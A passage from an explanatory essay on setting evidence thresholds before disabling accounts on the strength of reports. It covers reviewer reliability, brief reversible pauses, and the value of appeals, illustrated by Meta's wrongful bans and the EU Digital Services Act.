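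The procedure would also have helped in the attack on Tor. A hosting company that received a complaint could have checked its network records and found no trace of the suspicious packets.

A human reviewer adds little if she sees only the system's summary. Suppose she independently approves 95% of correct designations and 20% of false ones. Her approval then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If she approves everything, the ratio is 1 and her approval adds no evidence. Testing her on cases whose answers are already known would show how well she distinguishes correct designations from false ones.

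The main drawback of the second step is that some real offences leave no independent evidence. If a harassment victim's only proof is her own account, her report would trigger an inquiry but no designation. The operator can still take measures that would do little harm to the accused if they are innocent, such as giving her a different supervisor. It can also keep her report in case evidence appears later.

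### Acting before the inquiry ends

Four steps take time, and malware can spread through a company in minutes. A short, reversible action has a low H, so the threshold formula allows it at a lower probability. If pausing an account for an hour does an innocent user 10 units of harm and could prevent 990 units of loss, the operator needs a probability of only 1%. The insider's report is enough to justify the pause, but still not permanent action.

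An attacker will claim that every case is an emergency. The operator should therefore base L on what the target can do, such as its access to a payment system, rather than on how alarming the report sounds. The operator should also count the harm of the response itself, which can be fatal in a swatting attack.

The pause must end automatically unless the operator finds independent evidence. Otherwise it becomes permanent while the case waits in a queue. The operator must also limit repeated pauses, since an attacker who can trigger one every hour has effectively disabled the account. Even an hour may be too long for a hospital's server or a news site on election night, so some targets need a higher threshold.

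### Meta's account bans and the value of an appeal

A 90% threshold means that up to one in ten disabled targets may be innocent, even if every probability is correct. Suppose the operator disables 1,000 targets, 100 of them innocent, and appeals restore 80 of the innocent ones and 90 of the dangerous ones. If restoring an innocent target prevents all 900 units of harm from disabling it, and restoring a dangerous one causes 100 units, the appeals prevent 72,000 units of harm and cause 9,000. Slow appeals prevent much less, because most of the harm has already happened.

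In 2025, BBC News reported that Meta had wrongly accused Instagram users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned them. Some had appealed without success, and Meta restored their accounts after journalists contacted its press office. Thousands of people signed a petition blaming automated moderation and an unfair appeals process. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

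These cases are better evidence about appeals than about Meta's error rate, and they don't show whether false reports caused any of the bans. The journalists' enquiries apparently led Meta to reconsider cases that its ordinary process had already rejected, much as the BBC's enquiries helped the victims of the copyright extortion scheme. An appeal that uses the same check as the original decision will usually reach the same wrong result.

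Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions independently, took up its first case about a permanent account ban in January 2026. The user had posted threats against a journalist, among other abuse, and Meta had disabled the account before it had enough strikes for an automatic ban. The Board asked for public comments on how to make permanent bans fair and how platforms should report on them. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual cases but can decline its policy recommendations.

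The European Union's Digital Services Act generally requires online platforms to give users reasons for a suspension and let them complain free of charge for at least six months. Platforms may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. If reliable appeals reduced the harm of a wrongful ban from 900 units to 300, the threshold for disabling a target would fall from 90% to 75%. An operator that corrects its mistakes quickly can therefore justify acting on less evidence than one that leaves innocent people locked out for months.
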